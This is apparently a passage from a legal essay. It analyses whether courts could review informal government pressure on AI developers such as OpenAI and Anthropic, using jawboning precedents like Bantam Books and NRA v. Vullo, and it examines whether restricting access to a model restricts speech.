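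A challenge to the request is weakest on whether the request had legal consequences. A plaintiff could argue that it had the same force as an order, because OpenAI had just watched Anthropic turn down a request and receive an order. But the sanction OpenAI had reason to fear was an export control. The better the plaintiff proves that officials were using that power, the easier it becomes for the government to claim the ECRA exemption for the request as well.

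### Ways into court

An agency document can bind people in practice even if the agency denies it. In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), power companies challenged Environmental Protection Agency guidance on how often plants had to monitor their emissions. The guidance ended with a disclaimer that it was not final agency action and gave nobody enforceable rights. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the disclaimer as boilerplate and set the guidance aside, because EPA officials and the states that issued permits were treating it as binding.

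Three years later the same court reviewed a press release in which the EPA announced that it would not consider certain pesticide studies, because companies could no longer rely on them. Lin relied on that case in treating Hegseth's post on X as final. The government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, had told her in March that the post "itself does not impose obligations on contractors", according to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*. Lin answered in her ruling that the department could enforce the post by quietly denying contracts to companies that disobeyed. She also reasoned that if courts could not review orders that an official had no power to give, officials could avoid review by acting without authority, which is what review should catch.

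This reasoning could apply to jawboning, but Hegseth had issued a command in absolute terms. To use it against the August framework, a developer would need evidence that officials treat the review as compulsory, such as an agency rejecting every bidder that skipped it. Kessler's July remark about BIS's tools for dealing with developers that stay out is some evidence, but one remark at a hearing proves little about practice. Such evidence is harder to collect because the text is unpublished.

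Claims that officials exceeded their powers work better against orders than against requests. Legion's complaint alleges that Commerce exceeded its powers under ECRA. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system for model releases would need new legislation, which supports the view that officials could not order OpenAI to wait. But an official who makes a request does not claim any power, so a company cannot argue that the official exceeded it. Such claims are also hard to bring against a presidential order. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim because the company had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing, and because the Supreme Court held in Dalton v. Specter (1994) that a President does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute.

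Constitutional claims avoid most of these obstacles. In Franklin, the Court left the President's actions open to constitutional challenge. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The Court held that he could not sue under the APA, because Congress had left dismissals to the director's discretion, but that he could pursue his constitutional claims. ECRA's exemption covers only sections of the APA, so the same reasoning should apply to an export control.

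Lin ruled that eight agencies had taken final action when they cut off Anthropic, but that five others, including Commerce and NASA, had taken only preliminary steps. The APA claim failed against those five, but they still lost on the First Amendment and due process claims. Anthropic might have made a due process argument in June too, since the letter took effect at once. The government would have answered that the danger was urgent. Even if Anthropic had won, the models might not have returned quickly. In several earlier cases, the D.C. Circuit found that the government had given too little notice but left its designations in force while officials repeated the procedure.

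For a plain request, the constitutional route depends on showing that officials coerced the developer or otherwise made its decision their own.

### The European Union

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court of Justice review the acts of EU institutions "other than recommendations and opinions". Belgium challenged a European Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers, arguing that the Commission was intruding on matters that belonged to national governments. In Belgium v Commission (C-16/16 P), the Court held in 2018 that nobody can directly challenge a recommendation unless its wording, content, purpose and context show that it is really a binding act.

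That exception resembles Appalachian Power, but the European test puts more weight on the text and the institution's intention, while the American court looked closely at how officials used the document afterwards. A government or company that the Commission had only pressed hard would probably fail both tests.

European law offers an indirect route to review. A party to a case in a national court can ask that court to refer a question to the Court of Justice about whether an EU act is valid, and the Court accepts such questions even about non-binding acts. In a 2021 case brought by the French banking federation, the Court held that the banks could not have challenged the European Banking Authority's guidelines directly, but it examined their validity on a reference from a French court. A developer could try the same with a recommendation on AI models if a national regulator relied on it.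 This route would not cover a phone call from an official in Brussels, because the developer would need both a written recommendation and a national decision to challenge.

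## Where persuasion ends and coercion begins

Officials may urge a company to stop distributing something, but they may not threaten it into doing so. The Supreme Court has explained the difference in two cases, Bantam Books v. Sullivan in 1963 and NRA v. Vullo in 2024. Lower courts disagreed between those rulings about how much pressure counts as a threat, and Vullo leaves them some room to keep doing so.

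### The Rhode Island commission

In 1956 the Rhode Island legislature set up a commission to combat juvenile delinquency. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), its job was to educate the public about indecent books, investigate violations, and recommend prosecutions. It could not prosecute anyone or ban a book.

The commission's members read books and magazines and voted on whether each was fit for minors. They then sent booksellers and distributors a list of the 106 titles they had rejected, according to Lakier, and thanked them for their cooperation in removing the titles. They mentioned that the local police chief had the same list, and that the attorney general would act for the commission if anyone failed to comply. In some cases a police officer called a few days later to ask what the recipient had done. Nearly everyone took the titles off sale,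 and in 1960 the commission claimed credit for the "new look" of Rhode Island's newsstands.

Four publishers sued. The state replied that the commission only gave advice, and Rhode Island's highest court agreed, since a distributor could ignore the notices and had nothing to fear from a trial if the books were not obscene. Justice William Brennan, writing for the US Supreme Court, granted that a distributor who ignored the notices would have broken no law. But he wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them, and concluded that the distributor had not complied voluntarily.

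The commission got a book off the shelves with a letter, without the proof of obscenity that a prosecutor would have needed in court to convict a bookseller. The Court treated this as a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it reaches the public, which the Constitution allows only if judges supervise it closely and rule quickly. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* summarises the decision as requiring adequate procedural safeguards.

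The justices never asked whether any of the listed books was obscene, which annoyed Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented. Under the ruling, police could still talk to a distributor privately if they really meant to help the distributor obey the law. The Authors League of America had asked the Court to forbid all official blacklists, even those issued without a threat, but the Court did not go that far.

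### Intent or force

After 1963 some appeals courts asked mainly what the official was trying to do. Others also asked how hard the official had pushed.

Backpage.com v. Dart (2015) illustrates the inquiry into intent. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, told them to stop letting customers use their cards to pay for its ads, and cited the federal law against money laundering. His staff then phoned to say that he was planning a press conference, and that its tone would change considerably if the companies cut their ties with the site. Both companies did so, and employees at one thought the sheriff's conduct looked like "blackmail".

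The Seventh Circuit ruled against Dart even though he had no power to prosecute anyone for money laundering and the companies denied that he had coerced them. It relied partly on a memo, quoted by Volokh, in which a member of Dart's staff had suggested sending the companies "reminders" of their own potential liability. The judges found it sufficient that Dart had meant to frighten the companies and that they could reasonably have understood him that way. They added that even an empty threat would have been unlawful.

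In O'Handley v. Weber (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered whether a California election office had coerced Twitter by flagging a post in which Rogan O'Handley, a political commentator, alleged election fraud in the state. Twitter labelled the post and later suspended his account. The court found that the office had only made a request, which Twitter was free to judge under its own rules. It wrote that to count as coercion, a threat has to "overwhelm the private party" and in effect dictate that party's actions.

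These two results are easy to reconcile, since Dart made threats and the California office apparently made none. The choice of approach matters more when a threat is faint. In R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope (1984), a Pennsylvania borough wrote to a bank asking it to remove billboards from its land and mentioned possible "legal procedures". The bank hoped to develop the land, and its manager testified that one motive for agreeing was to stay in the council's "good graces", the same words a person familiar with the August AI framework used about developers. The Third Circuit found no coercion because the borough had used far less government power than Rhode Island had. A court that cared mainly about intent would probably have let the case proceed.

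The D.C. Circuit matters more than most appeals courts here, because plaintiffs can usually sue a federal agency in Washington and often do. It has tended towards the narrower view. In 1986 a Justice Department commission on pornography wrote to 7-Eleven and other retailers that a witness had linked them to the sale of pornography. The commission invited them to respond before it named distributors in its report, and said it would take silence to mean they had no objection. Many stopped selling Playboy and Penthouse, and some briefly dropped Cosmopolitan too. The district judge thought the letter's only purpose was to discourage sales.

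In Penthouse v. Meese (1991), the D.C. Circuit nevertheless ruled for the officials. The commission had no power to prosecute and had not threatened to, and the judges saw no reason why officials could not criticise a magazine as harshly as they liked. They conceded that the commission had come close to implying more authority than it had.

Seven years later the same court affirmed a ruling against Mumia Abu-Jamal, a death row prisoner. National Public Radio had cancelled his commentaries hours before the first was due to air, allegedly because members of Congress had threatened its federal funding. The trial judge held that the network still had a choice, since those members had no legal control over it and Congress as a whole controlled only a small part of its funding.

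In a brief published by the Alaska Department of Law (2024), a group of states argued to the Supreme Court that lower courts had departed from Bantam Books and were now "essentially requiring explicit threats".

### The insurance regulator

National Rifle Association v. Vullo began with an ordinary investigation. In 2017 Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, looked into Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. The policy covered gun owners for crimes they committed intentionally, which New York law did not allow, and the NRA was promoting it without a licence. Lockton and Chubb, two firms involved in the policy, suspended it.

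In February 2018, a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later, according to the NRA's complaint, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, met senior executives of the insurer Lloyd's. She told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA, and raised technical violations in policies unrelated to guns. She allegedly said the department would be less interested in those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

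In April Vullo sent letters encouraging the insurers and banks she regulated to review their ties to the NRA and manage the "reputational risks". She and Governor Andrew Cuomo also issued a press release urging companies to drop the group. Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's later paid fines of $7 million, $1.3 million and $5 million, and promised not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance even where it was legal.

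The Second Circuit threw out the NRA's case because it considered the letters even-handed and the meeting a normal negotiation with companies that had broken the law. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech.

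To decide whether an official has crossed that line, the Second Circuit had looked at four factors:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official had regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

Several appeals courts use this list, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Sotomayor accepted it as a useful but incomplete guide. No single factor decides a case. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to warn lower courts against treating the factors as a checklist, because the Second Circuit had erred by considering the NRA's allegations one at a time.

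The allegations looked much worse when read together. Vullo could open investigations, refer companies for prosecution and negotiate large penalties. She had allegedly tied her enforcement to whether Lloyd's dropped gun groups, although nothing suggested that groups other than the NRA had unlawful policies. Lloyd's board minutes recorded that the investigation had turned the gun issue into "a regulatory, legal[,] and compliance matter". Carry Guard was illegal, and Vullo could pursue violations of insurance law, but not in order to silence the NRA.

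The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out a weakness in this reasoning. Sotomayor used the Lloyd's meeting to show that the industry would have read the April letters as threats, but only Lloyd's and the department knew about the meeting. The objection is fair for the other insurers and the banks, but weaker for Lloyd's, which knew about both the meeting and the letters.

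The ruling also came at an early stage, when courts assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true, and Sotomayor noted that the evidence might later show something different. Lakier points out that the NRA could make some of its allegations only because a confidential source had told it what happened. The NRA never got to prove its case against Vullo, because the Second Circuit held in 2025 that she was immune from its claims for damages.

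### How small a threat

Lakier believes Vullo settled the disagreement among the lower courts in favour of the inquiry into intent. On this reading, officials may never use a threat or a promised benefit, however small, to try to make a private party suppress speech, even if the attempt fails.

Lakier has practical reasons for wanting such a rule. Officials usually apply informal pressure in private, so a judge can rarely measure it precisely. Companies that carry other people's speech often give in to slight pressure. If the speech that angered the official also angered the public, a company can say it was worried about its customers. A plaintiff who had to prove that the threat was strong enough and that it caused the company's decision would lose many cases in which an official had tried to censor someone.

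The opinion supports this reading most strongly on promised benefits. The government's lawyer, who took part as a friend of the court, argued that an official who offers to "look the other way" in return for compliance is no better placed than one who threatens to prosecute, and Sotomayor quoted that argument with approval.

That passage could matter for AI developers because Lutnick lifted the Fable 5 controls on terms resembling the bargain Lloyd's allegedly made, in which a regulator held back a sanction in return for promises. But a plaintiff would have to show that officials wanted Anthropic's promises in order to restrict speech.

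There is also good legal support for treating failed threats as coercion. Sotomayor opened her opinion by saying that officials cannot "attempt to coerce" private parties into suppressing views, and she treated the recipient's reaction as only one factor among several. The Third Circuit had reasoned in 1980 that people should not lose their protection because they were brave enough to resist. But Rhode Island's booksellers and New York's insurers had given in, so the Supreme Court has never had to decide a case in which a threat failed.

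The argument that small threats count as coercion is the weakest. Sotomayor set no minimum size for a threat, which favours Lakier. However, Vullo was a powerful regulator in the middle of an investigation, and Sotomayor wrote that the more power an official has, the less free people feel to ignore them. Lakier argues that the ruling casts doubt on R.C. Maxwell and Penthouse, but the Court cited both without criticism. It also quoted the D.C. Circuit's doubt, in Penthouse, that officials violate anyone's rights by criticising or embarrassing a company if they threaten no sanction. Sotomayor also said that the Court was breaking no new ground.

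Lakier concedes that lower courts may read the decision as little more than a ruling on its facts. Derek Bambauer, another legal scholar, has already read it that way and complained that the Court decided the case on procedural grounds. Lakier's interpretation fits the Court's reasoning better, because if the wrong is using state power to silence people, it is hard to see why a small threat would be acceptable. But a judge could take the narrower view without contradicting anything the justices wrote, and Penthouse remains binding in Washington unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court overrules it.

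Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in a concurring opinion that proof of coercion does not by itself show that anyone's speech rights were violated, because governments coerce people all the time by enforcing laws. A court still has to ask who was coerced into doing what, and why. Jackson thought that pressure on a printer or a bookshop fits the censorship theory well, but that pressure on an insurer fits better as retaliation, in which the government punishes a speaker for past speech.

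### What officials must remain free to say

Vullo argued that a ruling for the NRA would "wreak havoc at all levels of government" because regulators would not know when they could criticise the companies they oversee. In Penthouse, the D.C. Circuit similarly worried that officials would hardly be able to speak if their every criticism of a publication could violate the First Amendment.

Sotomayor wrote that officials may condemn views as forcefully as they like and try to persuade others to follow them. Voters are the main check on what officials say. A threat made in a closed meeting is different partly because voters never hear it.

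Lakier adds that officials informally regulate speech only when they attach a penalty to a command. Under this test, President Biden could accuse social media companies of killing people by spreading medical misinformation, as long as he did not suggest that the government would punish them. Lakier admits that some regulators may hold back useful guidance for fear of a lawsuit. They can reduce that risk by explaining their reasons, citing the relevant law and being clear about their powers. The Rhode Island commission did none of this for the 106 titles, so booksellers had to guess why it objected to them.

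Volokh, who was one of the NRA's lawyers, accepts that officials sometimes need to persuade. A detective might ask a newspaper to hold a story that would tip off suspects, and an official might show an editor evidence that an opinion piece is false. But Volokh also draws on labour law, where courts judge an employer's remarks about unions by how employees, who depend on the employer, would understand them. Companies may be just as sensitive to hints from their regulators.

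Effective disclaimers are difficult to write. When the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency passed reports about posts to social media companies, it assured the companies that it would not act against them whatever they decided. Volokh thinks the assurance would have done little good, because the companies had no reason to fear that agency and were more likely to worry about antitrust enforcers, the FBI or a change in the law.

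The hardest case for both sides is an accurate warning. Suppose an official tells a developer that its new model may need an export licence. Bantam Books allows the conversation if the official believes this and wants to help the company obey the law. The same statement may be a threat if the official raises the licence to get the company to do something that no export rule requires. A judge would have to infer the purpose from the circumstances, which is one reason the exact words of such conversations matter so much.

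### Persuasion as a routine

Some judges have thought that officials can violate the First Amendment without threatening anyone. In Missouri v. Biden (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had probably done so through "significant encouragement", by advising social media companies so closely on health misinformation that the companies' decisions were no longer their own. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on standing in Murthy v. Missouri, so it is no longer binding.

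Lakier thinks this test is too broad and that Vullo weighs against it by requiring coercion. Under the test, FBI officials could be liable for persuading a platform to close an account by telling it the account was a front for the Islamic State, even if they didn't coerce it.

Volokh is more sympathetic, at least when the requests become systematic. He compares them to airport searches. Screeners who find drugs while looking for weapons may tell the police, but the Ninth Circuit held in 1989 that the government may not build a programme that rewards screeners for reporting things other than weapons. Similarly, occasional requests to a publisher could be lawful, but an established system of them might not be. Volokh admits the analogy is imperfect, since it concerns searches and government employees.

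If courts accepted this argument, it would apply more easily to the August framework than to any single phone call, because officials and developers now have a standing arrangement for early access and for choosing trusted partners.

### Rulings since 2024

The best-known rulings since Vullo have involved open punishment. In 2025 the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey each won a challenge in federal court in Washington to an executive order that President Trump had issued against them. The government appealed all three rulings. Lakier sees the orders as attempts to make firms choose different clients, and the firms' victories as a sign of what the rule against jawboning can do. But Trump had signed and published the orders, and the firms sued on their own behalf, so the judges did not have to decide whether a polite request implied a threat.

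Media organisations have had a few similar victories. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, temporarily blocked the Federal Trade Commission from enforcing a sweeping demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. She found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Elon Musk's platform X. The commission appealed.

Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic this August also rested mainly on retaliation, the theory Jackson had recommended for pressure on business relationships. Under that theory, the company did not have to show that anyone had made a veiled threat.

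Courts have had fewer chances to rule on implied threats. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), criticised the comedian Jimmy Kimmel on a podcast. Carr said broadcasters could take action on Kimmel, or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead", and added, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended the show and brought it back within days. Volokh told the Senate that the remarks may have been an unconstitutional threat. They look like a stronger case than Vullo's letters, because Carr spoke publicly and mentioned consequences. But a broadcaster that needs FCC approval for its licences has little reason to sue.

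This reluctance goes back at least to the 1970s, when another FCC chairman, Richard Wiley, pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence out of early evening programmes and threatened them with a hearing that he said they would not like. The networks did not sue, so the writers' union did. Network executives testified that the decision was theirs alone. The judge gave more weight to documents written at the time, and found in 1976 that the threat of regulation had been indispensable to the decision. An appeals court set the ruling aside and sent the question to the FCC, which cleared Wiley in 1983.

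### The GPT-5.6 request

The request to OpenAI in June 2026 was a hint at most. Assuming for now that limiting who can use a model limits speech, the four factors give a mixed result.

As far as outsiders know, the wording was mild. In June, an official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, which sounded more like a rule than a request. But the official was speaking to a reporter, and OpenAI may have heard something gentler in private.

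The two White House offices that made the request have no regulatory authority over AI developers. A court that considered only that fact would probably side with the government, as the D.C. Circuit did in Penthouse. But both offices work for the president, who also directs the Commerce Department, and Commerce had just demonstrated its power over a model. The Second Circuit held in the Staten Island billboard case that an official without direct power over a company can still threaten it, and Justice Sotomayor cited that decision with approval.

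OpenAI's reaction is ambiguous evidence of coercion. Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval suggests he thought the company needed permission. OpenAI also complied while objecting in public, as a company might if it felt it had no choice. Altman later called the process "very productive", but a court could give that less weight, just as the judge in the television case trusted documents from the time over what executives said afterwards. But OpenAI might also have complied without any threat, because it wanted good relations with the White House.

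No one is known to have mentioned consequences to OpenAI. The plaintiff's best evidence is the timing, because the request came about two weeks after Anthropic refused a request and received an order. The order against Anthropic was in the news, unlike the Lloyd's meeting, so the plaintiff can show the context without evidence of what OpenAI knew privately. Kessler's July remark about Commerce's tools may have described a threat that already existed, but he made it after OpenAI had complied, so it cannot explain OpenAI's decision.

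The disagreement between intent and force would matter less than usual, because an export control can take a model off the market overnight. If officials did threaten one, the threat was strong enough to satisfy any court. It would be harder to show that they made the threat at all. A judge who followed Lakier might let a case over the Anthropic episode continue past the first stage. A judge bound by Penthouse would probably want some sign that officials had linked the request to a sanction. On the public facts alone, a plaintiff would probably lose at trial under either approach.

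The government's security motive would help its case but might not be enough to win. Rhode Island's commission lost even though it also had a sympathetic aim, protecting children. A plaintiff would still have to connect the pressure to speech, for example by showing that officials wanted to control what the model could say and to whom.

Several missing facts could change the outcome. The most important is what officials said to OpenAI, including whether anyone mentioned Anthropic, export controls or government contracts. OpenAI's internal messages from that week would show how the company understood the request, much as the Lloyd's minutes did. It would also matter whether officials explained their reasons and told OpenAI that it could refuse, and whether Commerce had already drafted a letter in case it refused.

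Evidence about other developers would also help. If one had refused a similar request without consequence, the government could argue that compliance is voluntary, but no such case is public.

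## Whether restricting a model restricts speech

A First Amendment claim over the GPT-5.6 request could succeed only if limiting who can use a model also limits speech. The jawboning rulings bar officials from using threats to get what the First Amendment forbids them to order, so they do not help a plaintiff whose complaint is not about speech. For example, a fire marshal who threatens to close a bookshop unless the owner clears the emergency exit has coerced the owner but has not restricted anyone's speech. If the marshal made the same threat over a book in the window, the case would resemble Bantam Books.

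According to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball wrote during the June crisis that the most important legal questions in AI all concerned the First Amendment, and that people had to get past the idea that "code is speech". That idea comes from 1990s lawsuits over encryption software.

### Code and weights

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed permission to share it with other cryptographers. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition, and that he would need an export licence for the source code, his academic paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. Under later Commerce Department rules, posting such code online counted as exporting it if foreigners could read it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit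 panel held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment.

The ruling is not settled law, though people often cite it that way. The court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). The government then rewrote its rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

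The better precedent is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but might need a licence to export it electronically. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function matters only when a judge weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether national security outweighed Junger's rights.

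Model weights fit this reasoning badly. Mark and Scher point out that nobody discusses trillions of individual parameters, and they compare weights to machine-readable object code, to which the Ninth Circuit did not extend its ruling. They think training algorithms have a much better claim to protection, since engineers write them in a readable language and universities teach them. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study might reply that this also communicates something. But a court that agreed would still have to consider what the weights can do, and judges have mostly upheld limits on software for that reason. In 2008, a federal court in Arizona let stand the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, despite his argument that code is speech.

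The encryption cases would most help a developer that wanted to publish its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their weights private throughout June, so their customers would need a speech argument based on what the models write.

### A model's output as its developer's expression

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI developers, who choose the training data, set the model's aims and decide what it will refuse to do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined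 the majority but asked in a separate opinion whether decisions that a company leaves to an AI system still reflect human editorial judgment.

Trial judges have since applied Moody differently. In June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle again treated content moderation as protected in the Florida case, but sent the case to trial, Masnick reported on Techdirt. In August a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law on addictive feeds. He called a minor's personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests and held that it was not speech, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. Techdirt's scathing *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reads the decision as protecting a platform that blocks posts but not one that recommends them. If other courts took that view, a model's refusals would have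 a stronger claim to protection than its answers, because the developer decides what to block while each answer responds to a user's request.

The best-known chatbot ruling left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate exchanges with it. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects books and films. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, observes that the company could therefore defend a right to receive something the court would not yet call speech. The parties settled in January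 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge treated ChatGPT's output much more like a publisher's. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had made up an account of him embezzling money. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the host was a public figure and had not shown actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. That requirement exists only because of the First Amendment, but the judge never discussed whether it applies to a chatbot.

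The next ruling may come from Florida, where OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, a victim's widow, argues that the company cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have settled whether restricting a model restricts speech.

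Sceptics say that a language model strings words together by probability, without meaning anything by them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) concludes from this that a model's output is not speech. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, it and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a brief in the Garcia case that the words reflect choices by developers and users, and that without any protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That is a strong reason to protect what chatbots say about politics, but a weaker reason to protect every use of a model, because a court could protect a chatbot's political answers and still let officials control who uses it to break into computers.

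### The user's right to receive information

Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965) gives users an argument that does not require the model to be a speaker. Congress had told the Post Office to hold mail from abroad that officials considered communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because people would hesitate to ask the government for such mail. Many of the senders were foreign governments, which probably had no First Amendment rights. Justice William Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that the addressees could still assert their own.

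Dobson Santiago pairs Lamont with a 1976 case in which the Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, largely to protect customers who wanted the information. On this approach, a judge would ask whether the words on the screen meant something to the user, regardless of what produced them. An appeals court once rejected a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person, but it did not consider whether someone who wanted to hear Blackie might have had a claim.

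Mark and Scher are more cautious. A falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it, and they think courts will still look for a human intention behind the output. They find it in the user, who prompts the model in order to express something, so the output is an amplified form of the user's own speech. Both theories would usually protect the person typing the prompt.

A right to receive any words a machine produces would be far too broad. Dobson Santiago concedes that such a right would defeat the claims of Setzer's mother and every later plaintiff, and so would protect only ideas and information, not a product's functional design. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager does so with words.

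Limits on access are even harder to fit under Lamont. A security firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could have asked OpenAI's previous model about the same flaw and received an answer. The firm lost a better answer, or work that the older model could not do, whereas Lamont's addressees would have lost particular publications. When a model works as an agent, running commands and patching files, people may never read much of what it writes. The right to receive information is therefore strongest when someone uses a model to learn or write, and weakest in automated bug-hunting, which is what worried officials. Murthy v. Missouri also made it harder for listeners to establish standing.

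### Access as conduct

The government would say that a model able to find a flaw and write a working attack is a tool, like a set of lockpicks, and that deciding who may have it regulates conduct. If a judge agreed, the First Amendment claim would fail immediately. Even if the judge disagreed, the government could still win, because courts uphold many rules that burden speech.

Courts examine a rule more closely when it singles out certain content. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive this strict scrutiny, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). Courts are most hostile to rules that favour one viewpoint over another. A content-neutral rule gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the two. A limit that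 keeps a hacking-capable model from everyone outside a vetted group, whatever they think or want to write about, has a good chance of getting intermediate scrutiny.

The government can win even under a stricter test. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that kept an American group from teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations the government had designated as terrorist. Teaching is plainly speech, but the Court did not require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that judges could accept limits on models based on future harms, at least for dangers as concrete as biological weapons. The work's sponsors call it a starting point on a topic outside their own expertise, according to the page for its later version, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Still, the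 inference from Holder seems sound.

The government would still need to show, as the Sixth Circuit wrote in Junger, that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce them. Anthropic reported in June that weaker public models had found the same flaws that Fable 5 found. If so, taking Fable 5 offline did little to keep those flaws from attackers.

The safeguards Anthropic added to end the controls raise a separate problem because they filter questions by subject. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* says reporters at The Verge and NBC News found that even the original filters sent "what are mitochondria" and questions about how mRNA vaccines work to an older model. Anthropic had chosen those filters itself, but the stricter cybersecurity filters came out of its talks with officials. Mark and Scher think a court could well apply strict scrutiny if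 the government requires filtering by subject. Officials therefore face less legal risk when they limit who can use a model than when they influence which subjects it will discuss.

### The Missouri letters

Officials have the weakest case when they object to a model's opinions. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. According to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, Bailey called the ranking objectively wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives.

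The letters threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices. Bailey also demanded all documents about suppressing or "down-ranking" any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". This demand could cover nearly everything about how a company trains its models, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Bailey did not write to Elon Musk's xAI, although its chatbot had recently called itself "MechaHitler".

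Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not include threatening an investigation to change how a company's products describe the president. The letters are an unusually clear case under Vullo's factors, since Bailey had the power to investigate and named the claim he might bring. How to rank presidents is a matter of opinion, and Missouri could not have passed a law requiring a higher ranking for Trump. Bailey had represented Missouri in Murthy, where the state accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies in much the same way.

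The companies' main legal risk was that a court might decide a chatbot's output is not speech, a question Conway had left open in Garcia. It would have been awkward for Bailey to argue that the ranking was not speech because it reflected no human choice. He had objected to it as a political view, and he wanted the developers' records because he suspected that they had chosen that view.

Bailey never sued and has since left office. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply, and it is not publicly known whether any of them changed its chatbot's answers. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School thought winning in court was probably not Bailey's goal. Internal emails that made fun of conservatives would have been useful to him even if the claim failed. The legal rule gives little protection to companies that would rather appease an official than fight.

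Developers do challenge published laws in court. xAI has brought First Amendment challenges to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools (Masnick, July 2026) and to a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Judge Jesus Bernal declined in March to block the California law for now and remarked that nothing in it suggested an effort to steer what models say. The Missouri letters did try to steer what models say.

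### The "woke AI" order

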